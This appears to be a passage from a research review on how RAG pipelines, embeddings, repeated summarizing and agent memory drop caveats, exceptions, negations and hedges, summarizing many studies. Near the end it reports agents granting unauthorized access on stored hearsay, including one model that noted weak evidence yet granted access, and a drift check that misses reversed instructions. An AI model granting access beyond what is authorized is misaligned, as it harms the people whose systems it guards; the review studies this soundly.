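After inspecting the results, Hiray and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to missing or incomplete context. Some questions depended on conditions, exceptions or links between sections that the retrieved chunks didn't fully cover, so the model applied only part of a rule.

The differences are about four questions in the first row and eight in the second, so the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. The paper also gives no count of the errors caused by a missing exception. The test is still useful because a lost condition usually changes the number in the answer, which makes the mistake visible, while in a prose summary it might go unnoticed.

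### Evidence from scientific papers and videos

A scientific paper usually states its main finding several times, and the wording may be more cautious in one place than in another. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used GPT-OSS-120B to rate how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusions of about 14,000 articles from eight journals. The scale ran from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). In six journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. In the other two, which covered the humanities and social sciences, the three sections had similar ratings.

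A RAG system that retrieves a chunk from the abstract may state a finding more firmly than one that retrieves a chunk from the discussion. The search is more likely to find the abstract, because it usually names the topic and states the result in a few sentences. Many systems also have no access to the discussion, since publishers often charge for the full text.

Thelwall didn't test chunking or retrieval. The ratings come from one model, which read each complete article. Thelwall didn't compare them with human judgments, considering this unnecessary because the question was how a model would interpret the text. The ratings measure how strong a claim sounds, so they don't show which caveats were missing from the abstract.

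Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, did test retrieved text. They used transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos, 64 of which they had labelled as misleading and 10 as sound. A model classified each video from the full transcript, a summary, retrieved passages, or sentences that another model had picked out as medical.

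| Input | Videos classified correctly (of 74) | Misleading videos accepted as sound (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 67 | 1 |
| Extracted medical sentences | 61 | 9 |
| Retrieved passages | 57 | 14 |
| Summary | 40 | 32 |

Formal hedges, such as "probably", "not necessarily" and "in some cases", made up a larger share of the words in summaries than in full transcripts, and their share did not change significantly in retrieved passages. Conversational hedges, such as "kind of" and "I wonder", became less common in both. Wake and colleagues suggest that misleading videos may have seemed more authoritative because the shortened versions lost this hesitant style and made technical and institutional terms more prominent.

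Trial reports and policies mostly use formal hedges, so the result is mildly reassuring for them. But a hedge rate is an average over a whole text, so it can stay the same even if the most important claim loses its "probably". A summarizer may also have added formal hedges that the speaker never used. The retrieval method, RAPTOR, makes the result harder still to interpret because it can return summaries of groups of passages as well as original text.

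The extracted sentences showed no significant change in either kind of hedge, but a hedge rate is a poor measure of missing context. One of the researchers marked the medical sentences in eight of the transcripts and found that the extracting model had selected only 192 of 845, or 23 percent. Extraction kept the hedges inside the selected sentences but lost any caveats in the other 653.

### Why standard tests overlook missing caveats

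Most research on chunking measures whether a search finds the answer, and a claim without its exception often counts as the answer. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of splitting documents. For questions whose answers could be quoted from the text, it counted a chunk as relevant if it overlapped with the answer. Under this rule, chunk 3 of the insurance policy would count as relevant even though it lacks the exception.

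In one comparison of chunking methods, those that needed more computation brought no meaningful improvement. Fixed-length cutting took less than a second per collection and put a relevant chunk among the top five results for 87.7 percent of questions on average. A slower method that cuts where the topic changes did so for 89.4 percent. Some methods that use language models to choose the cuts hadn't finished after 48 hours on several collections. These results justify fast chunking for simple factual questions, but they don't show which method keeps exceptions with their rules.

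Error lists have a similar gap. None of the 16 types of RAG error that Leung and colleagues describe is specifically a lost caveat. The closest is what they call context mismatch, in which chunking separates a passage from the words needed to understand it. In their example, someone asks why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer refers only to "the country", so the search ranks it too low and the model gives a vague reply about geography and climate. The insurance exclusion has the same problem because it uses a section number where the customer would write "cancel my holiday".

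A better test would count a search as successful only if it found both the answer and the conditions attached to it. Such a test could use ConditionalQA, which *KGCaRe* (2026) describes as a set of questions about UK government policy pages. The questions typically concern eligibility, procedures or exceptions, and answering them may require information from several parts of a page. Of the 285 questions in the development set, 63 have conditional answers. None of these chunking studies used ConditionalQA to compare how often a system finds an answer with how often it finds the conditions.

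### Contextual retrieval

Several methods are meant to restore the context a chunk loses when software splits a document. Anthropic introduced one of them, contextual retrieval, in September 2024. A language model receives the whole document and one chunk, then writes a note of 50 to 100 tokens explaining how the chunk fits into the document. The software puts the note in front of the chunk and creates the embedding and keyword index from the combined text.

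Anthropic's example is a chunk from a financial report that mentions 3 percent revenue growth without naming the company or the period. The added note supplies both, which limits the claim to that company and period again and helps the search match the chunk with a question about that company.

Anthropic measured how often relevant material failed to appear among the top 20 chunks, averaged over collections of computer code, fiction and scientific papers.

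| Method | Failed retrievals |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of the original chunks | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with notes | 3.7% |
| Embeddings and BM25, both with notes | 2.9% |
| The same, with reranking | 1.9% |

The notes alone account for a 35 percent reduction. Adding keyword search and reranking raises it to 67 percent.

For the insurance policy, the outcome depends on the note the model writes. A note for chunk 12 might be "From the general exclusions of a travel insurance policy", which adds none of the important words in the customer's question. A more helpful note would be "From the general exclusions, which also limit the refund when a customer has to cancel a holiday", which adds "refund", "cancel" and "holiday" and so makes both kinds of search more likely to find the exception.

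Chunk 3 also gets a note. If the note is "From the cancellation section, which explains refunds for illness", the promise becomes even easier to find, but the exception is still missing. The model that writes the note is briefly summarizing the chunk's place in a long document, and it can leave out a caveat as any summarizer can. In its prompt, Anthropic asks the model for brief context to improve the search and doesn't mention exceptions.

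A developer could change the prompt to ask which conditions elsewhere in the document limit the chunk. Anthropic recommends adapting the prompt to the subject, but doesn't report testing this version. The developer would also have to pass the notes to the answering model, because it won't see a caveat in a note that the software uses only for searching.

### Late chunking

Late chunking changes the order of the steps. The embedding model processes the whole document first and produces a list of numbers for every token. Only then does the software divide the document into chunks, and it averages the lists within each one. If chunk *c* contains *n* tokens and *h*ᵢ is the list for token *i*, then:

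embedding of *c* = (1/*n*) × (sum of *h*ᵢ over the tokens in *c*)

Ordinary chunking can use the same average, but each *h*ᵢ then depends only on text within the chunk. In late chunking, *h*ᵢ can reflect the whole document, so the embedding of chunk 12 might carry some information about cancelled holidays from the earlier sections.

Late chunking doesn't change the wording of the chunks, so it can't add a missing exception to chunk 3. It may help the search find chunk 12, but it may equally raise the rank of the promise. Length is also a constraint, since three of the four embedding models tested in *Reconstructing Context* (Merola and Singh, 2025) accept only about 8,200 tokens. Software would have to divide the 12,000-token policy before those models could process it.

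Merola and Singh found mixed results for late chunking. They scored searches with NDCG, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. On a collection of medical documents, late chunking raised one embedding model's score from 0.374 to 0.380 but lowered another's from 0.246 to 0.070. On a second collection, it lowered a third model's score from 0.630 to 0.503.

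On part of the medical collection, contextual retrieval scored 0.317 and late chunking 0.309. That test used only about 50 questions, and the final answers did not differ notably in quality. Merola and Singh conclude that neither method is a definitive solution. They also scored each document by its best chunk alone, so a system that found the promise would earn the same credit whether or not it also found the exception.

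### Returning the surrounding passage

Hierarchical retrieval, also called parent-passage retrieval, searches small chunks but can give the model the larger section they came from. That section can include a caveat that the search missed. In the insurance policy, the full cancellation section might include a rule that customers must report an illness within 14 days. The general exclusions are in a different section, and only the whole policy contains both sections.

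The system in Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *HiChunk*, expands a passage only under certain conditions. A trained model first identifies the document's sections and subsections, and software divides them into small pieces. When the search has found at least two pieces from the same section, the system checks whether their combined length reaches a threshold:

threshold = (*P* / 3) × (1 + *u* / *T*)

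Here *P* is the length of the section, *u* is the number of tokens already selected, and *T* is the maximum. For a section of 1,200 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the threshold starts at 400 tokens and rises to 500 once the system has selected 1,000. If the pieces reach the threshold and the section fits in the remaining space, the system replaces them with the whole section.

This rule favours topics that fill much of a section. A single matching sentence doesn't bring in its neighbours, even if the next one begins with "except". On questions whose evidence made up a substantial part of one passage, the method found 81.0 percent of the evidence, compared with 74.1 percent for ordinary fixed-length chunks. On two collections where the evidence was usually one or two sentences, the improvement was only about one percentage point.

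To preserve caveats, a system could simply return the whole section whenever any part of it matches the query. This would use more tokens but recover nearby exceptions more reliably.

### Repairing incomplete chunks

Another approach is to check the retrieved chunks for damage. *Efficient RAG with Intent-Aware Retrieval and Semantics-Preserving Chunking* (Puspitasari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to look for sentences that stop midway, pronouns without a clear referent and broken lines of reasoning. If a chunk seems incomplete, the system joins it to the chunks before and after it, and the small model condenses all three. Finally, the system checks for parts of the question that the evidence doesn't cover and runs a new search for them.

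This can restore an exception that a cut has separated from its claim. But the promise on page 6 is a complete, grammatical sentence, so nothing in it would lead the model to mark it as damaged. Even if the model did mark it, the exception is nine chunks away, and Puspitasari and colleagues acknowledge that their repair can fail when the missing information lies beyond the neighbouring chunks. The final check wouldn't help either, because the question doesn't mention earlier medical treatment.

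The condensing step may also remove a caveat that the search had retrieved, because the small model shortens three chunks with the question in mind.

On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles, removing the repair stage lowered the system's F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) from 66.9 to 59.5. The advantage over ordinary RAG is less clear, because the paper reports ordinary RAG's score as 44.9 in one place and 57.7 in another, for what appear to be the same settings. Neither comparison measures whether caveats were preserved.

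### Giving the model the whole document

If the model receives the entire insurance policy, page 24 is in its prompt whatever the customer asks. Of these remedies, only this one guarantees that the exception will reach the model, and the policy is well within the length for which Anthropic recommends this method. For a larger collection, a system can search for the right document and then supply all of it. Wake and colleagues conclude that full transcripts may be safer than shortened ones if they fit in the prompt and the cost is acceptable.

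Even when a model has the whole document, it must notice that an exception applies. Hiray and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers that GPT-OSS-120B gave with the full credit card agreement in its prompt. In 27 of them, it had missed a condition such as a minimum fee, a deadline or an eligibility rule. Closed models available at the time did no better overall. When they wrote programs for their calculations, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each answered about 79 percent of the questions to within 5 percent of the correct value, the same share as GPT-OSS-120B.

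Newer models may miss fewer conditions, but in the research reports described earlier, most of the overstatement remained even when Claude Sonnet 5 had the full text of its sources. With the full policy, a model can answer the asthma customer correctly, but it must still connect a general promise on page 6 with an exclusion on page 24, and ask about earlier treatment before it promises a refund.

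## Negated findings in search

Large collections, such as a library of trial reports, don't fit in a prompt, so they still have to be searched. Search is particularly unreliable with negation. "Nelotrine reduced mortality" and "Nelotrine did not reduce mortality" report opposite results, but an embedding model may represent them with almost the same numbers.

### Why opposite findings get similar embeddings

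The two sentences share the drug, the outcome and most of their words. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives a similar example from medical records. The phrases "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" had cosine similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 in three embedding models.

Training explains much of this. Developers usually train an embedding model to place a question's embedding close to that of a passage that answers it and far from those of other passages. Most of the other passages are about something else, so a model can do well by matching topics. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method separates texts with different content, whereas a statement and its negation have nearly the same content.

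Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, measured the effect with sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. Software negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. When people had rated the pair as almost equivalent, the models placed the partner closer in 77 percent of cases. When people had rated the pair as roughly equivalent, the models placed the negation closer about half the time. The models therefore place a negated sentence about as close to the original as a loose paraphrase.

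A small example shows how this can put the wrong passage first. Suppose a doctor searches for "trials where nelotrine did not reduce mortality", and the collection contains two passages:

- **Passage A:** "Death rates were similar with nelotrine and placebo."
- **Passage B:** "Nelotrine reduced mortality."

Only passage A fits the request. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and no single one for negation, but a simplified model could use three. The first represents the drug, the second represents mortality, and the third is positive for "no benefit" and negative for "benefit". The query is (5, 5, 1) and passage B is (5, 5, −1). Passage A is (5, 2, 1), with a lower second number because it never uses the word "mortality".

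similarity of query and A = (25 + 10 + 1) / (7.14 × 5.48) = 0.92

similarity of query and B = (25 + 25 − 1) / (7.14 × 7.14) = 0.96

B ranks first although its third number has the wrong sign, because its closer match on mortality outweighs that difference. If the third number were four times as large in all three lists, A would win by 0.94 to 0.52. Cao's remedy is to find the positions in an embedding that best distinguish negations from paraphrases and give them more weight in the same way, without retraining the model. Cao uses the new weights only for tasks that depend on negation, since the original weights may suit topic searches better.

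If the doctor had asked whether nelotrine reduces mortality, both passages would be relevant, and their similar embeddings would help the search find both. The risk would then be that a short list of results includes B but leaves out A.

### Negation in the source, the query and the answer

A negated source reports that something did not happen, such as a paper on a trial with a disappointing result. In a negated query, the user asks the system to leave something out. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands.

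Negated queries cause trouble because they name the very thing the user doesn't want. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, tested four embedding models on 3,452 such queries, including one about the location of one airport that asked for no mention of another. The document about the excluded subject appeared among the top five results for 73 to 89 percent of queries. Their remedy has a language model pick out the excluded subject, then lowers the score of documents that resemble it:

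score = similarity to the query − *β* × similarity to the excluded subject

With *β* at 0.3, the excluded document appeared in the top five for only 39 to 54 percent of queries, and the systems found the right document almost as often as before. With *β* at 1, excluded documents nearly disappeared, but the share of queries for which the systems found the right document fell from about 94 percent to between 78 and 84 percent. The method doesn't help when the negation is in the source, because a query such as "Does nelotrine reduce mortality?" excludes nothing that could be subtracted.

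A search that ignores negation may return the wrong passage, but the passage still contains its "not", so the answering model can take account of it. Better search can correct that error, but not one in which the model has the right passage in its prompt and reverses its meaning by deleting a negation.

Retrieval errors are easy to confuse with errors in the extract a search engine displays. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) begins with a Google result that seemed to advise people to hold down someone having a seizure and put something in their mouth. The source, a University of Utah page, had listed these as things not to do. Weller and colleagues present this as a failure of search, but Google had found a relevant page, and the danger came from the extract, which left out "do not".

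### The NevIR test

NevIR tests whether a search system detects negation when almost everything else is the same. Weller and colleagues took paragraphs that contained a negation and paired each with an edited version that removed the negation or changed what it applied to. In one paragraph, steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada"; in the edited version, it replaced nickel throughout the Americas. Paid workers then wrote two queries for each pair, one answered only by the first paragraph and one only by the second. They could not use any word that appeared in just one of the paragraphs, so systems could not succeed by simple word matching.

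A system ranks the two paragraphs for each query and gets credit only if both rankings are right. Random guessing gets each ranking right half the time, so it earns credit ½ × ½ = 25 percent of the time. Many systems do worse than this because a system that ignores the negation tends to rank the same paragraph first for both queries, which makes one ranking right and the other wrong, so it gets no credit.

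The table shows the percentage of pairs that systems got right in the original study and in the 2025 reproduction, which added newer models.

| Type of system | How it compares query and passage | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and related methods | Matches weighted words | 2.0–8.7 | 2.0–9.9 |
| Embedding model | Compares one embedding per text | 6.8–11.1 | 6.5–39.0 |
| Late interaction | Compares one embedding per word or word piece | 13.0–19.7 | 12.8–19.8 |
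| Reranker | Processes both texts together | 22.4–50.6 | 24.9–65.2 |
| Language model as reranker | Orders the passages in response to a prompt | not tested | 11.4–77.3 |

Late interaction can miss a "not" even though it keeps a separate embedding for each word, because it matches each query word only with the most similar word in the passage. In the examples that Weller and colleagues inspected for one such system, the negation word was never the best match, so it had no direct effect on the score.

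The 39 percent for embedding models in 2025 came from GritLM, a model trained both to write text and to produce embeddings. The next best, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, scored 22.6 percent, which is below chance. Among ordinary rerankers, a fairly small model from Jina reached 65.2 percent and beat much larger ones. Van den Elsen and colleagues suspect that the Jina model's training data contained more or better examples of negation.

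Scores varied most among language models. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 11.4 percent, GPT-4o 70.1 percent and o3-mini, a reasoning model, 77.3 percent. These models are old, and current ones may well do better. The set-up also matters. Llama 3.1 scored 29.7 percent in the reproduction, but *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) reports 74 percent for the similar Llama 3 8B when a prompt asked which of two documents was more relevant.

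The usual human benchmark is 100 percent, but it rests on only three people who each judged ten examples.

### Forms of negation

Negation takes many forms, and search tests cover some much better than others. Petcu and colleagues divide negation into five main types, illustrated here with nelotrine.

| Type | Typical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sentential | "not", "no", "none" | Nelotrine did not reduce mortality. |
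| Exclusion | "except", "besides", or quantity words | Mortality fell in all groups except kidney patients. |
| Affixal | "un-", "non-", "-less" | The treatment was unsuccessful. |
| Implicit | "fail", "lack", "deny" | Nelotrine failed to reduce mortality. |
| Contrasting | a pair of opposites | Mortality rose, where another text has "fell". |

They used a language model to sort the existing tests into these types. Of 225 NevIR pairs, 177 were sentential, affixal or implicit, and 31 seemed to contain no negation, so a good NevIR score is weak evidence of how well a system handles exclusions. In ExcluIR, which Kim and colleagues used, more than four fifths of the queries were exclusions.

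Petcu and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to write about 1,500 new examples covering all the types. The search systems did significantly worse on words such as "except" and "besides" than on other forms of negation. The examples are imperfect, since people ranked both documents correctly for only about 66 percent of the pairs. The result is still worrying for policies and drug labels, where exceptions often matter most.

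### Documents edited to contradict the original

NevIR compares two paragraphs in isolation. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested search in full collections that contained both a claim and its opposite. It started with 284 topics, each with a list of claims that a complete answer should include and the documents that support those claims.

A language model wrote a contradictory version of each claim, found the words in a document that supported the original claim, and rewrote only those words. In one document, a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection; in the edited version, it "often remains elevated". This produced about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. Two people checked 120 pairs and judged that the new claim contradicted the original in 90 and 78 percent of cases. They judged that the edited document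 no longer supported the original claim in 88 and 58 percent of cases, so some edits were probably incomplete.

The researchers added the edited documents and the new claims to the test, then measured how much of the required information appeared in the top 20 results. They compared BM25 with the embedding models Qwen3 and Jina. The coverage score in the table gives less credit for repeated claims and lower-ranked documents.

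| Measure | BM25 | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in coverage score | 0.083 | 0.140 | 0.146 |
| Drop as a share of the starting score | 16.8% | 22.3% | 24.5% |
| Drop in the share of claims found | 0.145 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Drop as a share of the starting value | 21.4% | 22.9% | 23.6% |

The embedding models' scores fell more on every measure, but Abrishamchian and colleagues caution that these models also started higher and so had more to lose. After adjustment for this, the three systems lost similar shares of the claims they had found, and a clear gap remained only in the coverage score. Any system's scores would probably have dropped somewhat, because there were more claims to find but still only 20 places in the list.

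The researchers also compared each original's score with that of its edited version. When an edit changed less than 2 percent of the document, BM25 scored the original higher in 84 percent of pairs, compared with 58 percent for Qwen3 and 56 percent for Jina. They conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions much better.

BM25's higher scores for the originals don't show that it can detect negation. The queries were the original topics, which didn't specify either version, so ranking the original higher was not a correct answer. BM25 only counts words, and it may have favoured the originals because some edits removed words that were in the query. In NevIR, where the query writers had to avoid such clues, a similar keyword method got only 2 percent of pairs right. The near-equal scores from the embedding models are stronger evidence, since they show how little reversing a claim changes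 an embedding.

### Similarity thresholds that accept reversed statements

Some software treats two texts as having the same meaning if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a fixed threshold. Developers use this check to remove duplicate documents, reuse earlier answers, grade answers and detect changes to an instruction.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited several similarity checks. One, from a working agent system, was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had drifted from the original by flagging any similarity score below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that broke the original meaning, and it flagged none because all scored above 0.83. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96.

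Changing the threshold would not have solved the problem, because a reversal often keeps more of the original wording than a faithful paraphrase. In Frias's examples, a typical reversal shared about 72 percent of its distinct words with the original, while a faithful full rewrite shared about 6 percent. The check performed even worse on changed quantities and on instructions weakened from "must" to "should" than on negations.

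Duplicate filters in a RAG system can remove documents that contradict the ones they keep. Frias tested a filter from LangChain, a popular RAG toolkit, at its default similarity threshold of 0.95. Depending on the embedding model, the filter discarded the contradicting document in 20 to 90 percent of cases. If a collection held two similarly worded trial reports, one positive and one negative, such a filter could remove the negative report before the answering model received it.

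The audit doesn't rule out that embeddings contain some information about negation. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal amounts of shared wording, the two best embedding models rated the paraphrase as more similar in 79 to 90 percent of comparisons. This advantage didn't carry over to ordinary text. One of those models did no better than chance on separately written examples. A check that also accounted for word overlap was 75 percent accurate on the first set of examples but 53 percent accurate on the second, where guessing would give 50 percent. The test sets were small and came from one project, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

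### Finding studies that contradict a claim

In medicine, a user may need the evidence against a claim as much as the evidence for it. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) built a system to find both. They developed it on about 5,200 research abstracts and scored it by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first correct result is ranked first, ½ if it is second, and so on.

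For contradictory studies, BM25 without a filter averaged 0.109. An embedding search with 25 negative versions of each query, such as "no effect of", scored 0.023. The paper attributes the lower score to embeddings, but a complicated scoring formula may have contributed. When the researchers kept only sentences with a negation cue and had a language model classify them, embeddings scored 0.766 and BM25 scored 0.750. This filtering seems to have mattered far more than the search method.

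Such a filter would miss "Death rates were similar with nelotrine and placebo" because it has no negation cue. The task also became much harder in a database of 30 million articles. In an official evaluation by human assessors, only 5 percent of the studies that the BM25 system returned as contradictory met the strict standard. Three of the eight systems evaluated found none.

### Training on contrasting pairs

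An obvious remedy is to train search models on the kind of pairs they get wrong. Petcu and colleagues trained three models on NevIR's training set and also tested them on MS MARCO, a standard collection of ordinary search queries, using mean reciprocal rank.

| Model | NevIR, after 1 round | NevIR, after 20 | MS MARCO, after 1 | MS MARCO, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model (multi-qa-mpnet) | 12% | 52% | 0.35 | 0.06 |
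| Late interaction (ColBERT) | 21% | 45% | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Language model (Mistral 7B) | 70% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Training taught the embedding model to handle negation but made it almost useless for ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues found the same loss. After training, the model no longer matched exact names reliably, and a query about one well-known person could return passages about others.

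Stopping the training earlier preserves more of this embedding model's performance on MS MARCO. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that the version with the best NevIR result scored 50.1 percent on NevIR and 0.06 on MS MARCO, while the version with the best average on both tests scored 48.9 percent and 0.20. Training on NevIR also transfers poorly to negated queries. Of the four models they trained on it, only a reranker improved on those queries.

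Training on more varied examples reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. They then trained an embedding model to move the negated versions away from the original and the hedged versions closer to it. Moving the hedged versions closer may make hedges harder to detect. The model's NevIR score rose from 8.1 to 40.6 percent. Its average over 56 general tests fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its score on the search tests among them, which matter more for a RAG system, fell from 43.1 to 35.8.

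*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) found a similar conflict. A model trained on opposed sentences could tell statements from their negations almost perfectly, but it was worse at finding paraphrases than the version without that training.

*NSFL* (2026) describes a method that needs no training. It compares the scores for a negated query and its positive counterpart, then amplifies the difference. This raised accuracy on individual NevIR queries by 7 to 10.5 percentage points, but the method needs both versions of the query, and users normally type only one.

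### Reranking

A reranker can improve how a search system handles negation without changing the embeddings used for the first search, because it can compare "did not reduce" in the query directly with "reduced" in a passage.

*Preference Is Not Position* (Bian, Xu et al., 2026) tested this on NevIR under more realistic conditions. For each query, combined embedding and keyword searches ranked passages from a collection of 2,081, and a reranker then reordered the top 20. The study also tried a small ranking model trained only to put the paired paragraphs in the right order.

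| Method | Both queries right | Right passage ranked first | Average reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined search alone | 10.8% | 33.6% | 0.58 |
| Model trained only on pairs | 21.2% | 28.2% | 0.31 |
| BGE reranker | 43.4% | 57.0% | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 14B as reranker | 59.0% | 59.2% | 0.75 |

The model trained on pairs shows why a NevIR score can mislead. The model ranked the right passage above its partner more often than the original search did, but it also moved the right passage from fourth place to 92nd on average. A RAG system that used the top 20 results would usually have missed both passages. The two rerankers improved the order of the pair and also moved the right passage up the list.

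Qwen3 produced the larger gain but took much longer to run. BGE, a small dedicated reranker, scored about 55,000 query-passage pairs in six minutes on one graphics card. Qwen3, which reasoned before giving each grade, took about six and a half hours to rerank the results on the same type of card. The two runs were not designed to compare speed, but the difference is large enough to matter in a system that has to answer within seconds.

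Qwen3 also often failed to distinguish the paired passages. It graded each passage from 0 to 4, and in 27 percent of cases it gave both the same grade, usually a 4. When the grades tied, the system kept the original search order, and these ties accounted for 61 percent of the remaining errors. Bian and colleagues suggest comparing tied passages directly, but they haven't tested this.

A reranker can only reorder what the first search found. Here both passages were in the top 20 for 96 percent of queries, partly because the collection was small. In a large medical database, reports of positive trials could fill all 20 places, so a system meant to find negative results may need a longer shortlist or a separate search for them.

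## What repeated summarizing removes

When a summary replaces its source, a model that shortens it further can't recover what the first model left out. It might add a warning about kidneys to a nelotrine summary because similar drugs carry one, but that would be a guess. When a search ranks the wrong passage first, the right one is still in the collection, and a better search can find it.

### Why losses accumulate

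Each pass is another chance to lose a qualifier. If every pass has the same chance *p* of keeping it, then:

chance that it survives *n* passes = *p*ⁿ

If a qualifier has a 90 percent chance of surviving each pass, it has a 59 percent chance of surviving five passes and a 35 percent chance of surviving ten. Real chains of summaries won't follow this formula exactly, because some qualifiers are easier to lose than others. If the easily lost ones disappear early, later passes remove a smaller share of the rest.

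In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) make the same point about compaction in AI agents, and add that the software must choose what to keep before it knows the next question. Knowing the type of question in advance may not help much. In one test, the researchers gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether a given item was among them. The answers were about as accurate as random guessing.

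Many agents keep a full record of the session, so they could summarize the original every time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at Claude Fable 5's prices, summarizing an 800,000-token session in 100,000 tokens would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes each time. Most agents therefore summarize the previous summary and whatever has happened since. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, warns users that multiple compactions (summaries that replace the earlier conversation) can make the model less accurate.

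### Five rounds of paraphrasing

Belem and colleagues had each of five models paraphrase single sentences, then paraphrase its own paraphrases, for up to five rounds. After each round, the judge compared the new version with the original and recorded whether it sounded more or less certain.

With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round, and the shares of strengthened and weakened findings then levelled off. With X-ray sentences, the strengthened share kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20 percent of them after one round and 40 percent after five. The weakened share hardly moved, and it stayed below 15 percent for every model except Llama.

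Claude's actual total implies that each round after the first strengthened only about 7 percent of the X-ray sentences that were still unchanged. If every round had strengthened a fifth of those remaining, the total would have reached 67 percent. The first paraphrase therefore strengthened more sentences than any later one, but the next four together strengthened about as many as the first.

The X-ray sentences contained 4.84 markers of uncertainty per 100 words and the scientific ones 1.54. Belem and colleagues suggest that the two fields may differ because repeated rewriting had more hedges to remove from the X-ray sentences, but they don't claim to have established the cause.

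The plateau for science offers limited reassurance, because the models had already changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of the findings by the end of the first round. The measure also counts each sentence only once, so if a finding became slightly firmer in round one and much firmer in round four, the later change adds nothing to the total. Repeatedly asking for a shorter version may also remove qualifiers faster than paraphrasing does, because the model has to cut words, whereas a paraphrase can be as long as its source.

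### How a stored memory turns a remark into a fact

Some AI assistants carry information between conversations using memory software, in which a model extracts short "facts" from what the user said. Developers call this step consolidation. In later conversations, the assistant may see only the extracted facts.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested whether this process turns hearsay into fact. In the main experiment, a user mentions in passing that Alice is now an "admin", although her real access level is the much lower "viewer". The memory software stores the remark, and in a later session an agent reads the stored memory and decides whether to grant Alice's requests for access.

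Kwon counts a remark as "laundered" if a store records that Alice is an admin without any word of attribution, such as "said", "noted" or "user:", and as "de-hedged" if the store records the claim without any marker of uncertainty. Two products, mem0 and LangMem, laundered all five versions of the remark, while a comparison store that saved messages word for word laundered none. Kwon also ran mem0 with four extraction models, and each de-hedged four or five of the five versions.

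These results show less than they seem to, because none of the five remarks contains a hedge. One is "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Another mentions the promotion between a comment about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye. The tone is casual, but the speaker states the promotion as a fact, so even an exact copy would meet the definition of de-hedging. The comparison store was also bound to score zero, because it labels each message "user:" and the measure counts that label as attribution.

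This part of the study shows that attribution disappears. mem0 stored "Alice made admin last Friday" as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". The new sentence is about as certain as the old one, but it reads like a staff record and doesn't show that the only source was a chat message.

A time limit can disappear in the same way. In another test, the user's remark about Alice had once been true, but she later lost her admin access. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their records and the agent didn't wrongly grant any requests. When it didn't, both kept the record of her promotion without marking it as out of date, and the agent wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem.

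### Which hedges survive

A smaller test in the same study does use real hedges. It involved a third product, Zep, which links facts in a network and revises them as new information arrives. Kwon gave Zep differently worded claims about twelve people and checked whether it stored an unqualified fact.

| Wording of the remark | Flat fact stored |
|---|---|
| "probably an admin" | 0 of 12 |
| "rumor has it" | 11 of 12 |
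| Attributed to someone | 12 of 12 |

Zep handled "probably" well but almost always dropped wording that marked a claim as rumour or attributed it to someone. It also kept the original messages, so the qualifiers were still in the store, but a later search could return the claim without them.

A hedge that survives storage helps only if it affects the model that reads it. Kwon put different wordings of the false claim about Alice directly into the prompts of five models. The table shows how often the models granted access that Alice shouldn't have had. The 81 percent in the first row is the rate across all unauthorized requests that the claim would have justified if true.

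| Wording of the claim | Unauthorized grants, range across models |
|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81% |
| "probably", "may", "might" | 0–13% |
| "unverified", "not confirmed", "never checked" | 0–27% |
| Rumour and hearsay, including "reportedly" | 27–54% |
| "reportedly" alone | 68–81% |

So the models were most likely to disregard the same wording that Zep usually removed. In their written reasons, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B treated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin" and never mentioned the hedge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases but granted access anyway. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, made unauthorized grants in only 5 percent of the rumour and hearsay cases, so newer models may be better at heeding such wording.

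The percentages come from invented cases and don't measure how often such errors happen in practice. Kwon repeated the wording test with an agent that approves spending. Flat statements again led to the most wrong decisions, but "probably" gave less protection than it had for access requests.

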